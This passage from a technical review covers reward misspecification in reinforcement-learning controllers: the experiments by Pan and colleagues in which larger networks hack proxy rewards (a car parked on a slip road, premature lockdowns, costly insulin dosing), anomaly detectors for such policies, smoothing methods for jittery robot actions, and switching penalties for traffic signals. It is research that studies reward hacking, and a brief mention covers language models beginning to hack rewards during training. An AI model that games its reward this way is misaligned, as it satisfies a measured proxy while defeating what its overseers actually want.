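| Atari | Penalises movement too little | No | No |
| Atari | Penalises shooting | No | No |

Pan and colleagues changed the width and depth of the networks, which varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Larger networks generally scored higher on the proxy, even where the true objective fell. Of the faulty proxies they tested, the one that underpenalises lane changes is the most similar to a switching penalty that is too small.

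### Why larger networks parked the car

In the merging task, the policy controls the acceleration of a few cars. For each one, it receives the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind. The other cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which drivers go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front.

The policies that parked the car on the slip road came from the larger networks. Smaller networks learned to merge, slightly slowing the traffic on the motorway.

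Parking can raise the average speed and still lengthen the average journey, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 cars are on a one-kilometre stretch of motorway and one car is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 20 metres a second, and each journey takes 50 seconds. If it stays parked, the other 20 travel at 25 metres a second and finish in 40 seconds. The average speed rises to 23.8 metres a second, even with the parked car counted as zero. After ten minutes, however, the parked car still hasn't finished its journey, and the average time spent on the trip has reached 67 seconds.

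The 20 motorway drivers save 200 seconds between them, so parking increases the total time only once the parked car has waited more than 250 seconds. A four-minute trial would favour parking on both measures. As with traffic signals, a short measurement period can miss a delay that keeps growing.

The small networks behaved better even though their reward was no better. They probably could not represent the parking policy well or did not find it in training, so a weakness in the learner hid the fault in the reward.

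### Early lockdowns and expensive insulin

The epidemic simulator models infections in a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day, the policy receives test results and raises, lowers or maintains the social distancing level, which has five stages. The true objective combines health, economic and political costs, and the faulty proxy leaves out the political cost.

Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than smaller ones. They kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so they did well on health and the economy. Pan and colleagues judge this result worse because restrictions were strict when the public could see few signs of infection, which might provoke unrest. Someone who gave less weight to political consequences might prefer the larger network's policy.

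The insulin task uses a type 1 diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Every five minutes, the policy chooses a dose based on the past four hours of glucose readings and doses. The proxy measures the patient's health risk, while the true objective is the expected cost of treatment for a patient who cannot easily afford it.

Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues found that the larger networks' treatment cost more overall, based on prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit for dangerously low blood sugar and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, an extra 10 units a day would cost $1,168 a year, so it would save money only if it prevented at least 0.87 visits a year.

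The choice of true objective is debatable here too, since many patients and doctors would put health ahead of expense. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reversed the roles, using a proxy that favours low cost and a true objective that measures health. The resulting policy saved money on insulin but let glucose levels move far outside the healthy range. Hacking in both directions fits Skalse's definition, which is symmetric. If optimising one reward can damage the other, the reverse is also possible.

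### Finer actions, better observations and longer training

Finer control over actions, like a larger network, can make a learner more capable. In the traffic task, Pan and colleagues kept the network the same and rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen step. Smaller steps let the policy control the cars more precisely, but the true objective got worse while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

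One possible explanation for the harm from finer control is that more precise actions let the learner reach more policies with nearly equal proxy scores. Training may then settle on one that does badly on what the proxy omits. The experiment changed the size of the steps between possible accelerations but not how often the policy acted, so it does not show what happens when a traffic signal makes decisions every second instead of every five seconds.

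Better observations had a similar but smaller effect. When Pan and colleagues increased the rate of random testing in the epidemic, which gave the policy more accurate information about infections, the true objective fell slightly and the proxy showed no clear change. Neither result is reward hacking in the strict sense, because the proxy did not improve.

With longer training on the Atari task where the proxy penalised movement too little, the proxy and the true reward both rose at first, but then the true reward fell while the proxy kept rising. That proxy had done no visible harm when Pan and colleagues varied only the size of the network. Their count of five harmful proxies out of nine therefore depends on how they strengthened the learner.

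### Hacking despite a positive correlation

A designer might check a proxy by measuring its correlation with the true objective. Pan and colleagues did this with 30 simulated runs for each of two policies, one saved in the first 1% of training and one with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was clearly positive in most cases, including cases where hacking occurred. It was lower for the trained policies than for the early ones, but still high.

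The exception was the speed proxy in the merging task, where the correlation was negative. But when Laidlaw and colleagues measured the same pair of rewards under a policy that imitates human drivers, they found a positive correlation, since faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. People hardly ever stop on a slip road indefinitely, so data from ordinary driving contain almost no examples of the behaviour that breaks this correlation.

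A high correlation is still some evidence in a proxy's favour. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, the most strongly correlated pairs showed no hacking and the negatively correlated pair showed the most. Between these extremes, the correlation predicted poorly which proxies were safe.

### Detecting suspect policies

If nobody can measure the true objective directly, a designer might look for unusual behaviour instead. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, Polynomaly, to test this approach. Each detector is given a trusted policy, usually one with a small network, and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic.

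The detectors run the unknown policy in the simulator and compare its action probabilities with the trusted policy's in the same situations. They measure the difference with either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance. The score is either the average or the range of this difference over the run.

The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

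| Task and fault | Labelled policies (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed near the merge only | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
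| Epidemic, no political cost | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. Detectors that used averages did worst on the epidemic and parked-car tasks. Using the range worked much better on both, perhaps because the range responds to a large but brief difference.

The benchmark is too small to rank the detectors with confidence. The first task has only 21 possible pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy, so a single pair in the wrong order lowers the score by almost 5 percentage points. One of the researchers labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made the task easier.

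The labels are also relative. The benchmark includes all four traffic proxies, even the one that did no harm as networks grew, yet most labelled policies count as problematic under both misweighted proxies.

Difference from a trusted policy is an imperfect sign of reward hacking, because a policy may also act differently when it has found a better way to do the task. A detector based on this difference cannot distinguish the two cases.

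### Later experiments in the same tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues later reproduced the damage in three of the four tasks. They trained policies on faulty proxies, with five random seeds each, and compared them with a base policy, such as one that imitates human driving. The table gives the median true reward; values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true objective |
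|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway merge | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin, with health as the true objective | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |

In every task, the same learning method did better than the base policy when trained on the true objective and far worse when trained on the proxy. This is strong evidence that the proxy reward, not a failure to learn, caused the poor performance. In the merging task, the fall was about 55,000 and the standard deviation across seeds was only 3,530, so the result did not depend on an unusual run.

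Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe the same behaviour, with cars blocking the slip road and lockdowns staying strict when infections are low. They also trained policies for longer on proxies they had corrected with human-style preferences. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic and epidemic tasks, but eventually got worse in the insulin task. Extra training can therefore expose faults that remain after a correction, though it is not harmful in itself.

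*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) follows the network designs of Laidlaw and colleagues, with one fixed design per task, so these experiments do not test whether harm begins at a particular network size. The traffic network has four layers of 512 units. The trusted policy that Pan and colleagues used for the speed proxy had a single layer of four units, so the later experiments cover only the large end of the range of network sizes.

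### Whether the change is really abrupt

Pan and colleagues report that four of the five declines were abrupt. Beyond a certain network size, the policy behaved differently, and the proxy rose and the true objective dropped, both quickly. They conclude that extrapolating from smaller networks is not enough to catch every case of hacking.

The behaviour itself could change suddenly, since a car either merges or stays parked. Small changes in a reward can cause such jumps. At the invented junction that serves 9 vehicles a minute, changing the proxy from x + 0.99y to 0.99x + y switches the best policy from serving only the main road to serving only the side road. Karwowski and colleagues found a similar jump in an environment with two states, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw small changes in learned rewards cause large changes in performance.

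Pan and colleagues kept the reward fixed and changed the network. Under a fixed reward, the geometric theory predicts a turning point rather than a sudden drop, so a drop at a certain network size needs a further explanation. One possibility is that only networks above that size can learn to park.

The choice of metric can make a drop look larger. In the example with 20 motorway cars, the parked car raises the average time to 67 seconds after ten minutes and 210 seconds after an hour, although its behaviour is the same. Average speed cannot grow this way, yet it also rose quickly at the threshold. The metric therefore probably exaggerated the drop in the merging task but did not create it.

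The small number of network sizes is a more serious problem. If an experimenter spaces ten sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale over a thousandfold range, each network has 2.2 times as many parameters as the one before. A change that happens gradually as the network doubles in size will then look like a jump.

Chance can also make a small change in behaviour look abrupt. For the benchmark, Pan and colleagues averaged each traffic policy over five runs. A policy that parked the car in 20% of runs would have a 33% chance of never doing so in five. Its score could then look normal, while a slightly larger network that parked more often would seem to behave completely differently.

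Researchers could settle the question by training several networks from different random starts at each of many closely spaced sizes near the threshold, and recording how often each network parks the car. A jump from almost never to almost always between neighbouring sizes would show that the behaviour changes abruptly, while a steady rise would mean that the earlier experiment had sampled too few sizes or runs.

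Even an abrupt change may be predictable. *SimHack* (2026) uses patterns learned from reference training runs of language models to predict when detectable hacking will begin in a new run. The predictions captured how the onset shifted with model size, learning rate and the order of the training prompts. A comparable test for controllers would use training records from small networks to predict the size at which larger networks start to park the car.

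## Oscillating actions in drones, robots and other machines

A traffic signal has only a few phases, but a motor command can take any value within a range, and a learned controller may change it many times a second. The commands often jump back and forth even when the machine's state has barely changed. These jumps waste power, heat the motors and wear out parts, much as switching a traffic signal too often wastes green time.

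One example is Neuroflight, a drone controller that Koch and colleagues trained in simulation to turn the pilot's desired rates of rotation into commands for the drone's four motors. They designed the reward carefully to encourage smooth control, but only a handful of the trained controllers were fit to fly. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) report in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* that Neuroflight's oscillating commands could overheat the motors or even make the drone unflyable.

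### How researchers measure smoothness

The simplest measures of oscillation compare successive actions. *Athena-WBC* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training humanoid robots, uses the average of ‖aₜ₊₁ − aₜ‖², the squared change in the action from one step to the next, and calls it the action rate. For controllers that choose from a short list of actions, *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2021) measures the share of steps on which the action differs from the previous one.

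These measures treat a zigzag and a steady climb alike, because the action sequences 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 2, 3 both change by 1 at every step. In *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024) therefore penalise the difference between successive changes, aₜ₊₁ − 2aₜ + aₜ₋₁, which is 2 or −2 throughout the zigzag and 0 throughout the climb. Their method, Grad-CAPS, also divides this difference by the net change over the two steps, aₜ₊₁ − aₜ₋₁. In a zigzag, the second move largely cancels the first, so the net change is small and even a small zigzag receives a large penalty.

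Mysore and colleagues instead break the command signal into waves of different frequencies and compute

Sm = (2/(n·fₛ)) Σ Mᵢfᵢ

where Mᵢ is the amplitude of the wave with frequency fᵢ, n is the number of waves and fₛ is the number of commands per second. A wobble of a given size counts ten times as much at 50 hertz as at 5, and lower scores are smoother. Most later studies use this score, but it is only comparable within one task and one study. The same learning method scored about 0.009 on a pendulum task in the tests by Mysore and colleagues, and 0.42 on a newer version of it in those of Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*.

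A motor that never moves gets a perfect score on all of these measures, so they mean little without a measure of task performance. They can also miss slow oscillations. Some of the humanoids that Jiang and colleagues trained kept swaying gently, and stronger smoothness penalties did not stop the swaying, probably because the action changed so little at each step.

### Penalising jumps in the policy itself

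The method that Mysore and colleagues introduced, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), leaves the reward unchanged. It adds two penalties to the objective that training maximises:

J − λ_T‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ − λ_S‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄)‖

Here J is the usual objective, π(s) is the policy's action in state s, and λ_T and λ_S set the strength of the penalties. The temporal penalty compares the actions in two successive states. The spatial penalty compares the action in the current state with the action in s̄, a state made by adding a little random noise to the current one. The spatial penalty therefore discourages the policy from reacting strongly to sensor noise.

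The CAPS penalties depend only on the network's outputs, so the training algorithm can calculate how to adjust the network to reduce them. A switching penalty in the reward works less directly, because the algorithm first has to estimate how each action affects future penalties.

For the drone, Mysore and colleagues replaced Neuroflight's elaborate reward with a simple one that rewarded following the pilot's commands and keeping a minimum thrust. They trained ten controllers and compared them in real flights with the best Neuroflight controller and a PID controller, a standard formula that involves no learning.

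| Controller | Tracking error (degrees a second) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS (both penalties) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS used 79% less current than Neuroflight and 40% less than the PID controller. Mysore and colleagues report the first figure as a reduction of almost 80% in power. However, CAPS had 79% higher tracking error than Neuroflight, though they judged it still acceptable for flight. CAPS and Neuroflight differ in their rewards as well as their penalties, so the saving may not be due to the penalties alone.

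Mysore and colleagues attribute much of Neuroflight's oscillation to differences between the simulator and the real drone. Their scores suggest that most of it was already present in simulation, where Neuroflight scored 3.23, compared with 4.3 in flight. These differences had a much larger effect on the controllers with only the temporal penalty, whose score rose about twentyfold, from 0.056 to 1.10. The score with both penalties rose about eightfold.

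Filtering the commands of a finished controller, an apparently easier solution, changes how the machine responds to them. In a simple tracking task, Mysore and colleagues found that some filters made a trained network overshoot and one made it lose control completely. They had some success training networks with filters on simple tasks, but not on the drone.

### Keeping the previous action

A controller that must choose between actions such as changing lanes and braking cannot average them. Chen and colleagues designed a method called policy inertia for such choices. A second network takes the state and the previous action as input and outputs a number β between 0 and 1. The controller repeats its previous action with probability β and otherwise follows its ordinary policy. If that policy would change the action half the time and β is 0.8, the combined controller changes it 10% of the time.

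For any ordinary policy, some choice of β provably gives a combined policy that oscillates no more than the original and earns no less reward. This guarantee is weak because setting β to zero everywhere satisfies it without changing the policy. Experiments provide stronger evidence. In all four simulated driving tasks and all four Atari games tested, agents with policy inertia changed actions less often than a DQN or soft actor-critic (SAC) and earned similar rewards.

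SAC adds a bonus for choosing actions at random, which helps it explore but can also make its actions oscillate. Some of the jitter in SAC controllers may therefore come from this bonus rather than from the designers' reward or errors in learning.

The second network learns from the same objective as the ordinary policy, with no extra penalty for changing actions. In an overtaking task, it learned to keep the car going straight when the ordinary policy favoured a needless lane change, but it allowed a necessary one. The many other changes it prevented apparently earned the ordinary policy little or no reward.

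### Which states should have similar actions

The spatial penalty in CAPS generates states with random noise, so it may enforce similar actions in states that the machine would never reach. Kwak and Hwang's method, ASAP, uses only recorded states. It treats two states as similar if the machine could have reached either of them from the same previous state. An extra network output predicts the next action from the previous state, and a penalty pushes the actual action towards that prediction. ASAP also includes the Grad-CAPS penalty on zigzags.

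In Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated control tasks, ASAP lowered the smoothness score (lower is smoother) by an average of 43.3% with PPO and 27.9% with SAC. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the score with PPO fell from 1.709 to 0.179, but the total reward fell from 2,902 to 2,691. On the two-legged Walker, the score fell from 1.764 to 0.345 and the reward rose from 2,654 to 3,128. The rewards varied by about 1,000 between runs, so neither change is strong evidence that ASAP affects reward.

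ASAP helped more clearly in a more detailed simulation of a Franka robot arm, where it reduced the arm's average distance from its target from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. When the arm had to lift a cube, the average reward hardly changed, but rewards varied twice as much. Kwak and Hwang think the smoothing limited exploration, so some of the controllers did not learn the task properly.

A group that included both of them later argued that a spatial penalty may not be needed. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) use only the temporal penalty and increase it steadily from zero during training, a method they call CATS.

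Their argument starts with two states, u and v, that can both lead to the same next state s′. The temporal penalty draws the action in u towards the action in s′, and does the same for v. Two actions that are both close to a third must also be close to each other. Let L_T be the average squared difference between successive actions, and L_S the average squared difference between the actions in pairs such as u and v. Ahn and colleagues prove that

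L_S ≤ 2L_T

The proof does not cover nearby states that never lead to the same next state, but in many physical systems nearby states tend to have similar futures. On Hopper with PPO, CATS reduced an estimate of L_S from 0.384 to 0.006.

The table shows part of their comparison. Ant is a simulated four-legged robot, and each figure is an average over ten training runs.

| Method | Hopper with PPO, reward | Hopper, smoothness score | Ant with SAC, reward | Ant, smoothness score |
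|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 2,658 | 1.162 | 3,656 | 2.286 |
| CAPS | 2,440 | 0.471 | 3,482 | 2.264 |
| Grad-CAPS | 3,309 | 0.578 | 3,609 | 1.940 |
| ASAP | 2,780 | 0.441 | 3,588 | 1.383 |
| CATS | 3,002 | 0.222 | 4,251 | 0.557 |

Across five tasks and both learning algorithms, CATS lowered the smoothness score by 63.2% on average, and the average reward did not fall in any of the ten combinations. This is partly because Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS for each task and chose the smoothest setting that kept the reward close to its original level. They tuned one competing method the same way but ran CAPS, Grad-CAPS and ASAP with settings from earlier work.

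A fairer test compared the two CAPS penalties separately at equal levels of smoothness. Policies trained with either penalty earned similar rewards when smoothing was moderate, but the temporal penalty preserved much more of the reward when smoothing was strong, probably because it restricts the policy only in the directions the machine actually moves.

The spatial penalty may still be useful when sensors are noisy. At the highest noise level on Walker with PPO, CAPS had a smoothness score of 0.961 and CATS had 1.116, with almost equal rewards. Using both penalties also worked better in the drone flights, though Mysore and colleagues applied the temporal penalty at full strength from the start of training.

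### Whether the reward or the network causes the jitter

One explanation for oscillating actions is that the reward leaves out wear and energy use, so it doesn't penalize jitter. Rapid switching between extremes can then even be the best policy, as in bang-bang control. The other explanation is that the network outputs very different actions in almost identical states, even when a smoother policy would score as well or better.

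A smoothness penalty reduces jitter in both cases, so the reduction alone does not show the cause. As with flickering lights, a better test is to score a smoother policy on the original reward. If the score stays the same or rises, the jitter was not increasing the reward. If it falls, the fast changes may have increased the reward, or the smoothing may have blocked useful actions or disrupted learning.

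Mysore and colleagues built a task in which the best policy is obvious. The controller receives its distance from a target on a line and chooses how far to move. With no noise or momentum, the ideal action equals that distance. The trained networks still learned to make large moves in one direction or the other. If the target is 0.2 away, a move of 1 overshoots it by 0.8, so the controller kept jumping around the target. CAPS brought the actions much closer to the ideal. The reward did not cause the oscillation, since the smooth policy also tracks the target better.

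Lee, Cao and colleagues tested SAC on two moving targets, one following a smooth cosine wave and the other a square wave with sudden jumps. On the cosine wave, Grad-CAPS reduced the average action change from 0.29 to 0.17 and improved the reward from −16.6 to −14.2, so the original jitter was a failure to learn. On the square wave, CAPS barely reduced the average change, from 0.15 to 0.14, and worsened the reward from −14.3 to −18.6 because it penalised jumps that the task required. Grad-CAPS achieved the same 0.14 with no loss of reward.

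The pendulum task also shows that a loss of reward can come from the smoothing method. With SAC, Mysore and colleagues found that CAPS lowered the reward from −139.9 to −165.8, and concluded that the smoother controllers reached their goal more slowly. Ahn and colleagues also saw a lower average reward with CAPS, but CATS produced even smoother control with no loss. The timing of the penalty can also matter. On Ant with SAC, Ahn and colleagues applied half of CATS's final penalty throughout training, which gave almost the same smoothness as CATS but a reward of 3,129 instead of 4,251. Because the smoothness was so similar, the reward probably fell because enforcing smoothness early made good behaviour harder to find.

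Lee, Kwak and colleagues trace the network's errors to an earlier step in training. Many algorithms for continuous control train one network to estimate Q, the long-run value of an action, and adjust the policy towards actions with higher estimates. Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, calculate how far the best action moves when the state changes slightly. Under certain conditions,

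change in best action ≤ (M/κ) × change in state

M measures how strongly the state affects the slope of Q with respect to the action, and κ measures how sharply Q curves around its peak. Suppose M is 1 and the state changes by 0.01. The best action moves by at most 0.01 if κ is 1, but it can move by as much as 1 if the peak is so flat that κ is 0.01. A flat peak is the continuous version of a near-tie between two signal phases.

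Their method, PAVE, smooths the estimate of Q but keeps enough curvature around the peak. It changes neither the reward nor the rule for updating the policy. They added it to TD3, a widely used algorithm for continuous control. On Hopper, the smoothness score (lower is smoother) fell from 2.715 to 0.950, while the average reward rose from 3,056 to 3,305. PAVE gave the smoothest control on all six tasks and lowered the average reward on only one. This is good evidence that errors in the value estimate caused much of the jitter. The formula is less certain, because in five of the tasks the curvature it requires was present in only 14% to 47% of the states that ordinary TD3 controllers visited.

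Experiments with simulated humanoid robots also support the view that fast changes can earn reward. Jiang and colleagues trained 80-kilogram robots to copy recorded human movements, and varied where the smoothness penalty entered the training.

| Smoothness penalty | Success, general movements | Success, harder movements | Action rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the reward | 98.18% | 91.81% | 0.54 |
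| None | 99.46% | 95.33% | 1.46 |
| On the policy, CAPS temporal penalty | 98.75% | 93.30% | 0.85 |
| On the policy, Grad-CAPS penalty | 98.95% | 93.39% | 0.56 |

Without any penalty, the robots succeeded most often but moved much less smoothly. Grad-CAPS made them almost as smooth as the reward penalty did and reduced success less. It still lowered the success rate by almost 2 percentage points on the harder movements, which suggests that some rapid changes were useful there. The reward penalty also discouraged high torque and joint speed, so smoothness may explain only part of the lower success with that method.

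All of these comparisons measured success in simulation, which can hide the harm jitter does. Ahn and colleagues trained a Franka arm to hold its hand near a target, using a reward with no smoothness penalty. In simulation, the PPO controller oscillated strongly but still stayed within 10 centimetres of the target in every trial, so a smoother policy could not have scored higher. On the real arm, the PPO controller succeeded in only 8.3% of trials, compared with 50.0% for CAPS and 72.2% for CATS.

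### Charging for wear

A reward that leaves out wear can be corrected directly by including wear at a realistic price. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (2026) does this for a heat pump, whose compressor wears each time it starts. A replacement costs about €2,000 and a compressor is rated for about 150,000 starts, so each start costs €0.0133. The reward subtracts this cost, the cost of electricity, a penalty for uncomfortable temperatures, and an extra penalty for starts in quick succession.

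The controller can avoid the wear penalty by never starting the compressor or by never stopping it, so the rest of the reward must penalize whichever choice is wrong. Never starting the compressor eventually leaves the building too cold or too hot, while running it constantly may waste electricity unless the controller can lower the compressor's power.

*Transferring Multiple Policies to Hotstart Reinforcement Learning* (2023) penalizes each start of an industrial air compressor by the energy the machine uses in a minute at full power, or 120 kilojoules for a 2-kilowatt machine. At €0.30 a kilowatt-hour, this energy costs about 1 cent, close to the heat pump's charge. Neither amount shows how often a compressor would start without the penalty, but both are easier to justify than a weight chosen by trial and error.

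For many machines, the right penalty for each change of action is unknown, so designers have to search for it. *TARC* (2025) describes controllers that choose both an action and how long to hold it, and that receive a fixed penalty for each new decision. For a four-legged robot, penalties up to 0.001 made no difference. Between 0.001 and 0.005, the robot made far fewer decisions and earned as much reward for its task, so the extra decisions had been unnecessary. At 0.05 and above, the task reward collapsed. On a small remote-controlled car, changing the penalty had almost no effect on how often the controller made decisions.

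Penalizing changes of action can also do harm when the main reward is rare. Chen and colleagues subtracted 0.05 from the reward whenever a simulated car changed its action. This reduced oscillation in the overtaking task but was counterproductive at an intersection, where the car received few other rewards. They suspect that the learner settled on a poor policy because the penalty outweighed the little it had learned about the main task.

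## Tests of changed rewards and longer horizons

For a heat pump, the designer can base the switching penalty on the cost of wear. For a traffic signal, the designer has to weigh the penalty against drivers' delay, so it helps to express the penalty in vehicle-seconds, as the amount of extra waiting worth accepting to avoid one signal change.

### What a switching penalty is worth in waiting time

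Alemzadeh, Moslemi and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Traffic Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, subtract 0.002 from the reward for every second that a vehicle waits and 0.1 for every change of phase. The penalty for a change therefore equals that for 50 vehicle-seconds of waiting (0.1/0.002). Each change in their simulator also involves 5 seconds of yellow and all-red. With ten vehicles queued, this dead time adds 50 vehicle-seconds of waiting, so the phase-change penalty doubles the total deduction for a change. With 100 vehicles queued, the dead time adds 500 vehicle-seconds, and the penalty increases the deduction by only a tenth.

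Other terms in the reward can change this exchange rate. Taoyu Pan (2023), in *Traffic Light Control with Reinforcement Learning*, subtracts 5 for each change and 0.25 for each queued vehicle at every five-second decision. On those two terms alone, a change is worth 100 vehicle-seconds. But the reward also subtracts 0.25 for each second that each vehicle has been standing. A single car that stands for 15 seconds adds 8.25 to the total penalty over three decisions, so the controller should accept a change to save one driver less than 15 seconds. (The published weights also penalise every vehicle that crosses. At least one sign is probably a misprint, because Pan reports a positive reward in one scenario.)

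A calculation for the invented junction shows what happens when the weight is too small or too large. Suppose the simulator leaves out dead time, so only the penalty discourages changes. Each road receives *a* vehicles a second and releases 0.5 a second while its queue moves. If both greens last g seconds, the two queues together average a·g/(2(1−2a)) vehicles. A penalty worth P vehicle-seconds adds P/g per second. The sum of the two is smallest when

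g = √(2P(1/a − 2))

The table gives this green time for three penalties. The last column shows the shortest green that would keep queues bounded on a real road with 7 seconds of dead time.

| Total demand (vehicles an hour) | P = 1 | P = 50 | P = 500 | Green needed on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 s | 58 s | 184 s | 1 s |
| 1,000 | 3 s | 23 s | 72 s | 9 s |
| 1,500 | 2 s | 17 s | 53 s | 35 s |
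| 1,700 | 2 s | 15 s | 47 s | 119 s |

With a penalty of 1, the light switches rapidly at all but the lowest demand. A penalty of 50 works well at 1,000 vehicles an hour but gives greens that are too short at 1,500. A penalty of 500 is enough at 1,500, but at night it can keep a driver waiting three minutes at a nearly empty junction.

A fixed penalty leads to shorter greens as demand rises, although heavier traffic requires longer ones. To give the greens in the last column, the penalty would have to be about 7 vehicle-seconds at 1,000 vehicles an hour, 220 at 1,500 and 3,200 at 1,700. As explained earlier, adding dead time to the simulator removes most of this problem.

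The calculation assumes a horizon of many cycles. With a shorter horizon, a penalty on phase changes more easily leaves cars on quiet roads unserved. With the weights and γ of 0.99 that Alemzadeh and colleagues chose, the total discounted penalty for never serving a lone car on a side road is 20 times the penalty for a phase change. At γ = 0.8 the two penalties would be equal, and the controller would gain nothing by serving the car.

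Alemzadeh and colleagues tested their controller at three simulated junctions in California, each with three traffic patterns. In seven of the nine tests, vehicles waited less in total than under a fixed timetable. In the worse of the other two, they waited 229 minutes in total, compared with 139 under the timetable. The researchers attributed this partly to the form of the reward. However, the timetable also scored higher on that reward, −3.0 against −4.7, so the network had missed a better policy. The researchers did not count phase changes or train a version without the penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

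### Added rewards that cannot change the best policy

Some added rewards have no effect on which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this is true of any term of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential Φ assigns a number to every state. At a junction, Φ might be minus the number of queued vehicles, so that F is positive when the queue shrinks.

The proof adds up the extra rewards over a run of T decisions. *PhysEDA* (2026), a paper on electronic circuit design, sets it out step by step. Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses like a telescope:

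Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The starting state s₀ does not depend on the policy. In an endless run with γ below 1, the factor γᵀ shrinks the other term to zero as long as Φ is bounded. Shaping therefore adds the same constant, −Φ(s₀), to every policy's total. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the equivalent result for single actions. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

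For runs that end, the potential must be zero in every final state, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Suppose training uses 400-second runs with a decision every ten seconds and γ = 0.99, so that γᵀ is 0.67. If the final potential were not set to zero, 30 vehicles left in the queue at the end would lower the total by 20. A policy could then increase its total by rushing to clear the queue just before the simulation stops.

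Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, including which is best, so it cannot correct a reward that ranks flickering above steady greens. It can change the speed of learning, which makes it useful when a controller fails to find the best policy for a sound reward. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) discusses the ideal case, in which the potential Φ(s) is the highest long-run total reward that any policy can achieve from s. The expected shaped reward is then zero for the best action and negative for every worse one, so a controller can choose correctly by looking one step ahead. Nobody knows this potential before training, but a rough estimate may still help.

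A switching penalty is not potential-based. If the light at an empty junction stays the same, the state also stays the same and there is no penalty, so γΦ(s) − Φ(s) must be zero. With γ below 1, this requires Φ(s) = 0. The same argument gives Φ = 0 for the empty junction with the other phase green. Switching between these two states would then have a shaping reward of zero, but the switching penalty is not zero.

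For this reason, a switching penalty can change the best policy, which can repair a reward that favours flickering or damage a sound one. *Robusta* (2021) restates the second half of the 1999 theorem, which is that for any added reward that is not potential-based, there is some task in which it makes every originally best policy suboptimal. The theorem does not establish whether a particular junction is such a task.

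### Penalties that mainly speed up training

In *Adaptive Transit Signal Priority Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning and Connected Vehicles*, Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2024) of the Georgia Institute of Technology compared training with and without added penalties. They simulated a junction where one network controls ordinary traffic and another takes over when a bus approaches.

The first network's basic reward is minus the average delay. Two penalties can be added, one for when a side-street queue exceeds a threshold and one for when the light changes while the road with the green light still has a long queue. With the penalties, training converged much faster, but the final network's weights changed little.

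Neither penalty is potential-based, so the theorem did not guarantee this result. It probably occurred because the basic reward already discouraged both kinds of behaviour. The simulator included 4 seconds of yellow and red at each change, and with γ = 0.99 and three-second decisions the horizon was 300 seconds. If a controller ended greens too early, its reward would therefore include most of the resulting delay. Once it had learned not to end them too early, the penalties would rarely apply. Counting phase changes and measuring delay would compare the controllers better than examining network weights, since networks with different weights can behave alike.

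The penalties probably matter more for the second network, because its basic reward counts only bus delay and leaves out side-street queues. Kwesiga and colleagues chose the penalty and its threshold to balance bus journeys against side-street delay. In a test at 95% of the junction's capacity, the bus controller cut bus travel time by about 21% with little effect on other traffic.

In a later study of two junctions, *Integrating Transit Signal Priority into Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Vishnoi and colleagues (2024) describe the side-street penalty as a way to prevent excessive queues, especially early in training. A designer who wants a penalty only for that purpose can gradually remove it. PIES, a method described in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), reduces the added reward to zero by the end of training, so that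 the original reward alone determines the final best policy.

### Pressure as a reward

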